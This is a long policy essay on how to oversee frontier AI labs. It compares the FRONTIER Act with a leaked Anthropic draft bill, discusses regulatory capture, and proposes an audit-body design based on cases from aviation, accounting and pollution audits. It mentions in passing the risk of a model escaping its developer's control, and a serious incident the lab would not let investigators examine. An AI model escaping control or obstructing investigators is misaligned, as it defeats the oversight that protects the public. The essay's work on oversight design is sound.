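No US agency has standing power to shut down an AI lab that other labs consider dangerous. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take down two models in June, but it did so by improvising with export controls. The labs have no mutual insurer that sets their premiums by safety ratings, and no law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes.

Competition may be an even bigger obstacle. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could show each other how to prevent faults without losing customers. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Anthropic already redacts most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its research speed so that competitors can't use it.

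A lab can also gain when a competitor gets into trouble. Amazon was policing another lab, in a sense, when it took its concerns about Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary. The concerns may have been sound, but a company that sells its own models has a motive to exaggerate them. But if every lab has something embarrassing to hide, they may instead agree to go easy on each other.

INPO could also draw on expertise from outside the companies, because the US Navy had been running reactors since the 1950s. The institute's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. AI has no equivalent source of expertise, since most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the labs.

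AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. A catastrophe caused by one lab's model would probably bring harsh laws for every lab. But the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026 were public and serious, and they led to a voluntary accord, so executives may reasonably expect their companies to survive a competitor's accident.

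### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes its strictest duties apply. Later training and modification count towards that total, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by splitting the work into stages (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

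The duties grow with the size of the company. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds, which apply to the previous 36 months:

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Independent audit every year |
| Very large developer | $5 billion | $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Both groups would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An annual audit would check whether the company follows its plan, according to BillTrack50. A verifier would also assess whether the plan is good enough, which matters because a company can follow a weak plan perfectly.

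Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, who would have access to unredacted material, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Companies that broke the bill's reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce these rules, so a lenient administration in Washington couldn't block every case.

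The idea of licensed private overseers is older than the bill. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set goals, license private regulators to meet them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Competition would push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods. The threat of losing their licence if their clients caused harm would stop them from competing by being lenient.

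Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no donations from corporations, including the labs, has promoted a version of this model across the country and welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Its funding is reassuring, but the model has the same weakness whoever promotes it, because the developer still hires the verifier. Perhaps half a dozen companies would count as very large, so losing one client could cost a verifier a large share of its income. The government would have to be willing to withdraw a verifier's licence, and it might hesitate with so few verifiers available.

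Verifiers could also arrive after evidence has been changed or lost. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill needs records made at the time of each decision as well as truly independent verification. The KPMG case supports this, since staff there suggested revisions to files they knew the inspectors would check. METR's investigators couldn't question a model that OpenAI said it had deactivated, and a licence wouldn't have helped them, though a duty to preserve the model might have.

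LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so unless this one passes in the next few weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

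### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a lab and its models. The lab could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. They would have to tell the department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

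The draft keeps the market that Clark and Hadfield proposed but omits the licensing that was supposed to make it safe. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

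The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this. Gujarat's factories didn't need to offer auditors a bonus for clean reports, because the auditors knew the factories would choose next year's auditor.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would need to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

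Few of the known incidents would meet this test. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but nobody has suggested that it was about to injure 50 people. A court might decide that the next such attack could cost $1 billion, but the department would have to prove this before the attack happened, probably with evidence that the lab holds.

Involving a court would protect labs from political control. After its clashes with the administration, Anthropic has good reason to fear an official who can block a product without explaining why. But Congress could have protected labs by allowing a quick appeal after a model is blocked, which would leave the public at less risk while the court decides. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

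Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security rules and its handling of escaped models and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that the company had openly advocated since June.

Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". In November, Amodei proposed a more ambitious law, with testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He proposed principles rather than a bill, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic now accepts licensing or still wants the court test.

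### What would happen to state laws

Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic's draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

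State laws don't always require outside audits. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but legislators removed an outside audit requirement before it passed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would therefore give Californians outside audits that their state law doesn't require.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, shows how private verification can go wrong. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified them. This would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made a lenient certificate much more valuable, because victims would have found it harder to sue a company that had one.

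A weak federal law does more harm if it also overrides state laws. If Congress adopted Anthropic's draft and the auditors turned out to be lenient, states couldn't step in and the Commerce Department couldn't tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides the states, it should at least create a system that can change over time. That seems a modest request, since the technology changes every few months.

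### The dispute over motive

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his theory, which is close to Stigler's, a leading lab frightens the public and obtains expensive rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei replied that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that Anthropic had kept supporting regulation even though people accused it of capture for doing so.

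The texts of the rules are better evidence than either man's account of Anthropic's motives. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI, and SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The costs therefore fall mostly on incumbents and not on small startups, which is the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts. However, a well-funded newcomer could reach the FRONTIER Act's lower thresholds while still far behind the leaders. The under secretary could raise the thresholds, so companies just above them would have a reason to lobby for an increase.

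Sacks has a stronger case on slowing down, because a limit on the pace of AI progress would help whichever companies are ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He agrees, though, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Their companies are behind Anthropic, so they presumably don't see it as a trick to keep them behind. But all three men lead large labs, and a limit could protect them all from new competitors.

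Anthropic's draft better fits the opposite fear, that the rules will be too weak. Anthropic is the lab best known for supporting regulation, yet its bill was weaker than one that members of both parties had already introduced. If such an attempt succeeded, Carpenter and Moss would call it corrosive capture. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, and the draft suggests their fear was justified.

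Those interviews also covered how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. Influence through the media and influence through status each came up in seven. These counts reflect what a small group of experts thought of, and a form of influence that nobody notices could still be powerful.

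AI companies used several of these channels in 2026. Company leaders drafted the accord's principles, which is agenda-setting, and Anthropic was doing ordinary advocacy when it drafted its bill, which someone then leaked. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government, funding researchers independently of the industry and making companies' contacts with officials more transparent. The leak had some of the effect of greater transparency, since Anthropic promised to revise the bill within days of it becoming public.

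Congress hasn't adopted Anthropic's draft, so it isn't capture. But it gives researchers an unusually good starting point for Carpenter and Moss's test, which often fails for lack of documents. The FRONTIER Act's July text records what legislators from both parties wanted before they saw the draft. If the next Congress drops the licensing of verifiers or adds a court test like Anthropic's, researchers can compare the wording and ask the sponsors where the change came from.

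## Which designs resisted capture

Nobody has settled how AI auditors should work, so governments and companies can still copy the designs that resisted capture elsewhere. The table compares the eight cases on five questions about an overseer's design. Aviation has two rows because the FAA and the NTSB work differently.

| Case | Who appoints and staffs it? | Who pays? | Who writes the standard? | Who controls access? | What can it do, and what has it published? |
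|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | SEC appoints the board; many staff come from the big audit firms | Levy on listed companies | The board, with SEC approval | The board, by law | Can fine firms, but seldom did for most of its history; publishes faults |
| Aircraft certification (FAA) | Boeing chose and managed its own checkers before the 2020 reforms | Boeing | FAA | Boeing's managers, in practice | Can refuse approval; missed the flaw in the 737 MAX |
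| Crash investigation (NTSB) | President and Senate | Taxpayers | Writes no rules | NTSB, by law | Can only recommend; has often criticised Boeing and the FAA |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Factory chose the auditor; later a random draw | Factory; in the experiment, a central pool | State regulator | Factory, plus unannounced back-checks in the experiment | Regulator can close plants; false reports fell sharply in the experiment |
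| US testing centre | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | No binding standard | Labs, for unreleased models | Can't stop a release; recent reports name mostly Chinese models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government; some senior researchers came from labs | Taxpayers | No binding standard | Labs | Can't stop a release; has published serious faults in American models |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | The AI Act, plus a code that companies helped to shape | The Commission, by law since August 2026 | Can fine or withdraw a model; only questions and warnings so far |
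| Private evaluators | They hire their own staff; labs decide whom to admit | Donors or labs | Evaluators, within a scope the lab accepts | Labs | Can only publish, often with redactions; have criticised OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Each company | Mostly the companies | Each company | No announced powers; nothing published yet |

The worst results came where the company chose, paid and managed its own checker, as at Boeing and under Gujarat's old system. The accord allows the same arrangement. Hiring from industry is much less useful for telling the successes from the failures, because almost every body in the table recruits from the industry or relies on its engineers.

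The bodies with the harshest published findings (the NTSB, the British institute and METR) can't fine anyone or stop a product. Their findings may be harsher because companies have less to gain by influencing these bodies, or because publishing is all they can do. Penalties may still be useful, since the threat of closure seems to have mattered in Gujarat.

The American and British testing bodies had much the same design but very different records in 2026, because officials in Washington reportedly told the American one to stop publishing. With so few cases, a comparison can't separate the effect of a design from the effect of the people in charge, and only Gujarat had a proper comparison group.

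### Who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence for not letting companies choose their own auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, although it changed assignment, payment and back-checks together. Italy's reform mainly changed how towns got their auditors, by introducing a random draw, and the towns' finances still improved, so random assignment probably helps by itself.

There is less direct evidence on central payment. METR takes no money from the labs but still held back some criticism to stay on good terms with them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside reviewer and make the firm under review pay, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Who chooses the reviewer may therefore matter more than who pays.

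Companies can also give up control of money they have already promised. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Trustees also have to agree before a board member's contract ends. But the trust needs topping up, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the board still depends on Meta in the long run.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay the auditors, since an insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates a risk. This would work less well for catastrophes, because the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit. They found little evidence on any of the alternatives and didn't recommend one.

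The main cost of random assignment is expertise, because the draw may pick an auditor who knows little about the lab.

### A second check on the checker

Inspections made financial auditors more willing to report problems, judging by a comparison of foreign companies' auditors that the PCAOB could and couldn't inspect. The Gujarat design also included back-checks. A second check can fail if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose, as KPMG did because of a leak.

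*Audit the Auditors*, by Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), models two kinds of overseer. One is like a fellow professional, who gets hints about which audits are bad and then decides how hard to look. The other is like the PCAOB. It gets no hints but commits itself in advance to a level of checking. In the model half of all projects are bad, and an auditor spots a bad one with probability

*β* = (*L*/2*k*) × *a*

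where *L* is the auditor's penalty if the overseer catches a failed audit, *k* measures how costly the auditor's effort is, and *a* is the chance that the overseer catches the failure. Auditors therefore work harder when they expect more checking.

Suppose *L*/*k* is 0.8 and the loss from a bad project is also 0.8 times the overseer's own cost parameter (both numbers are invented). An overseer that decides after the audit, with no hints about which audits are bad, would catch about 37% of failures. If it could commit in advance, it would choose to catch about 48%, because the commitment makes the auditor more careful. Without a commitment, it would be tempted to save money once the audit was over. An expert who always knew which audits were bad would catch 80%.

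So the expert is the better choice only if the hints are good enough. Gao and colleagues also find that commitment becomes more attractive as checking gets more expensive, which seems relevant to AI. But their model assumes that both overseers always work for investors. This favours peer review, because it leaves out the danger that professionals will go easy on each other. Studies comparing the two systems in practice have had mixed results.

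A second check costs money and uses experts who could be doing a first audit elsewhere. It needn't delay a release if it happens afterwards, but by then it can only deter bad audits and is too late to prevent the harm.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

The NTSB could blame the FAA for approving a bad design because the NTSB hadn't approved it. The PCAOB, by contrast, writes the auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes firms, so a bad audit can also reflect badly on the PCAOB's own standards.

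The drawback of separation is that the investigator can't enforce its recommendations. Giving it more power wouldn't fully solve this. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. Separate bodies also need separate experts, who are scarce in AI, and recommendations take longer than orders to have an effect.

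### Published findings and a duty to reply

The transport department has to reply to the NTSB, but nobody has a comparable duty to answer the British institute or METR. Publication also lets outsiders notice pressure on an overseer. They could see the change in what the American testing centre published, but they can't see what Gujarat's regulator did with reports it kept secret.

The main objection to publishing audit findings is that some would help attackers or competitors. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the auditors examined, the overall result and its limits. Readers could usually tell from this statement whether the auditors had looked hard, but not whether their conclusion was right. Publishing takes little expertise, but arguments over redactions can cause long delays unless there is a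 deadline.

### Guaranteed access

Legal rights haven't clearly produced better access to AI models so far. Britain's institute got early access through labs' goodwill while the EU was still waiting, though the EU's enforcement powers hadn't yet started. But a lab can withdraw its goodwill after an unfavorable report, so a legal right is more useful as a minimum that the lab can't take away than as a replacement for good relations.

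The right also has to cover whoever holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it reliably, which hindered the audits. An auditor examining a hospital's AI system could have the same trouble if the law covered only the hospital.

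They also recommend letting auditors report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a lab can no longer get a clean report by withholding unfavorable evidence. Disputes about access will slow some audits, so someone other than the lab must be able to settle them quickly.

### Shares and later jobs

There is good evidence that future and former employers bias a checker, but it comes from patents, accounting and credit ratings. The evidence that rules remove this bias is weaker, and none of the AI cases tests whether they do. Cooling-off periods seem to have only small effects.

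These rules exclude more expertise than any other design choice here. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They suggest that recent lab employees could do narrow technical work as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They also note that former employees may struggle to sell shares in a private company at short notice. Until those employees can sell, it would be safer to keep them off audits of that company and its competitors.

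Audit firms can also have conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Goodfire's work for OpenAI is close to consulting, which shows why such a rule matters for AI.

### Protected funding and tenure

Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) argues that when a wealthy industry can apply much more pressure than the public can, an agency's independence depends on where its money comes from, what jobs its officials can take later, and whether it can publish information that people will notice, as well as on whether the president can dismiss its head. Lawyers often judge independence by the president's dismissal power, which Barkow argues overlooks why the agency needed protection in the first place.

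Barkow's argument has become more important because American courts have weakened protection from dismissal. Members of the PCAOB used to have two layers of protection. Only the SEC could remove them, and only for good cause, and the president needed good cause to remove SEC commissioners. The Supreme Court struck down this double protection in 2010, in the case that *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* discusses, which is partly why the SEC could later replace the board so easily. The court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies went further.

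Protected funding has a mixed record of shielding agencies from politicians, and it doesn't help if the president chooses the person who requests the money. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. In 2011 Metzger's *Designing Agency Independence* described such bodies as a welcome and unusual chance to test theories about agency structure. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, stopped most of its work and declined to request its next payment.

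The PCAOB's levy doesn't have that weakness, but the SEC approves the budget and could still cut it. AEI's *responding to the erosion of independent regulation* suggests that clearer laws, stricter disclosure and rules that nobody can change for a fixed time could partly make up for weaker tenure. Locking rules would make regulators slower to adapt, because a rule that officials can't change for three years may be out of date after one.

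### Seats for outsiders and paid dissenters

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. To get a lenient deal, a company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If the group became too friendly with the company, another group could compete for its place.

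The NTSB's party system similarly includes outsiders in investigations. A pilots' union, for example, has both the engineers and the motive to contradict Boeing. The drafting of the EU's code is a weaker example, because campaign groups could comment on it but had no real role in deciding what it said. Neither case isolates the effect of including outsiders.

An AI oversight group would need technical staff and would have to keep secrets. Its members should also come from outside the existing network of evaluators and lab staff. Researchers cited by Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in that network, where people know each other and think about risk in similar ways.

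A cheaper option is to employ someone to criticize the regulator. *Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) examines officials, such as ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers, whose job is to report on a financial regulator's failings. They have privileged access to the regulator but some independence in their budget, staff or priorities. McDonnell and Schwarcz expect them to help only "modestly".

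A dissenter won't last long if the people they criticise control their budget. The PCAOB had a permanent office to speak for investors, but in 2026 the board planned to close it. David Beim served once as a dissenter for the New York Fed, and because he was an outsider, he could refuse when officials asked him to delete an embarrassing remark. But he arrived after the crisis.

The Catholic Church employed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against candidates for sainthood. John Paul II reduced the role in 1983, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he then canonised more saints than any pope before him. But he changed the rest of the procedure at the same time, so we can't tell how much the advocate had limited canonisations.

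### When the two kinds of protection conflict

How to make an agency independent depends on "what we want the agency to be independent from", as Metzger puts it. Public funding makes an overseer independent of the labs but lets politicians cut its budget. Funding from the labs protects it from those cuts but makes it depend on the companies it oversees. Having ministers appoint the staff prevents companies from choosing friendly regulators, but ministers can then pick people who will do what they are told.

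Barring former lab employees closes one route for company influence, but the remaining staff may not understand what a lab shows them. They may also find it harder to stand up to politicians if nobody respects their expertise.

Some designs reduce the conflict by taking decisions away from both ministers and companies. If software draws the auditor at random, neither can choose a sympathetic one. A levy set by a formula leaves less to negotiate than an annual budget or a contract. A fixed publication date means nobody has to approve a report's release, so anyone who wants to stop it has to do so openly.

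Mixed funding can also help. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and separate committees review its research. Industry groups had attacked a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths, but the institute confirmed the study's findings in 2000. That result went against the manufacturers' interests, though one finding doesn't prove that the structure works.

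A second overseer in another country is useful too, since Washington's reported order didn't bind the British institute.

Someone still has to judge which auditors can enter the draw. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets a state agency approve outside verifiers of AI systems but doesn't require companies to use one. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Before SB 813 passed, the software trade group BSA objected that the bill had few objective minimum qualifications and left the agency to work out the criteria. BSA's members may prefer not to face such audits, but the objection is a good one, because vague criteria give both lobbyists and politicians a way to influence the list.

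### A design for an AI audit body

Suppose Congress wants a body to organise audits of the six companies in the accord and any others that reach the same size. The following design combines the parts that did best. The numbers are suggestions, and nobody has tested them for AI.

**Appointment.** A seven-member nonprofit board would run the system but conduct no audits. Most members would never have worked for a lab or an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government could take over. American courts might object to giving such a board power over companies, so national regulators should keep the sole power to impose penalties. One seat would go to a public-interest group with full access to the reports.

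Each lab would pay a levy according to a published formula, and the board would pay auditors a fixed fee whatever the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose capping each contributor's share of a similar body's funding at 20%. This cap needs at least five payers, so it couldn't be met if two or three labs left or merged. Paying auditors from a central pool also keeps them from depending too heavily on one lab's fees. If labs paid directly, a firm that divided its work equally among six of them would get nearly 17% of its income from each, and in other fields an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15%.

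To assign auditors to labs, Kalkar and colleagues would have auditors submit plans and let a committee choose among them, rotating among auditors when several qualify. This makes good use of expertise but gives the committee a lot of discretion. As a compromise, the committee could reject inadequate plans and then choose at random from the rest. The lab could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. An auditor would stay for two years and then move to another lab.

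Lead auditors would hold no shares in any frontier lab. Former lab employees could work as specialists but would not work on audits of their old company for five years, because the leniency among SEC reviewers lasted three to five years. The board might have to shorten this period because there are so few experts, and it should publish each exception.

Auditors would have access to the models a lab uses internally as well as those it plans to release, along with training records, incident logs and the safety plan. They could interview staff without managers present. Labs would have to preserve any model involved in a serious incident. If a lab refused a request, an independent arbitrator would rule on it within ten days, and the report would list anything the auditors still couldn't see.

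As a second check, the board would pick two audits at random each year and ask another team to repeat part of the work, without warning the first team. The law would fix this number so that a friendly or overstretched board couldn't quietly stop checking.

A public summary would appear within 60 days of each audit's end, alongside the lab's reply. The arbitrator, not the lab, would make the final decision on redactions. The national regulator would then have 90 days to explain publicly what it would do. Regulators in at least two countries would get the full report, although American security officials might resist sharing some of it.

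The next table ranks the parts of this design, from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Design choice | What it rests on | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together | Experiment in Gujarat | A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model |
| Random assignment alone | Gradual reform in Italy | Town budgets are very different from AI |
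| Outside inspection of auditors | Statistical comparisons of financial auditors | Firms can learn to predict inspections |
| Keeping people off cases about past or future employers | Statistical studies of bias in other fields | Less evidence that the rules cure it |
| Separate investigator and regulator | Case history | The NTSB starts with a known crash |
| Published findings with a duty to reply | Case history | Regulators can still refuse to act |
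| Legal right of access | Mixed case history | Goodwill has sometimes worked faster |
| Levy and fixed terms | Mixed case history | Politicians have found ways around both |
| Public-interest seat or paid dissenter | Mostly argument, with a few examples | The overseer can ignore or abolish them |
| Appointments by several governments | Argument alone | Governments may not agree to share power |

The six companies could start on much of this without a law, by paying into a common fund and letting a third party draw their auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an American precedent from before the Federal Reserve. Banks in New York belonged to a clearing house, which inspected any member that people had begun to doubt and published the results. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed inspection. But a bank needed the clearing house to do business, whereas an AI lab could leave a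 voluntary audit fund and keep selling its models.
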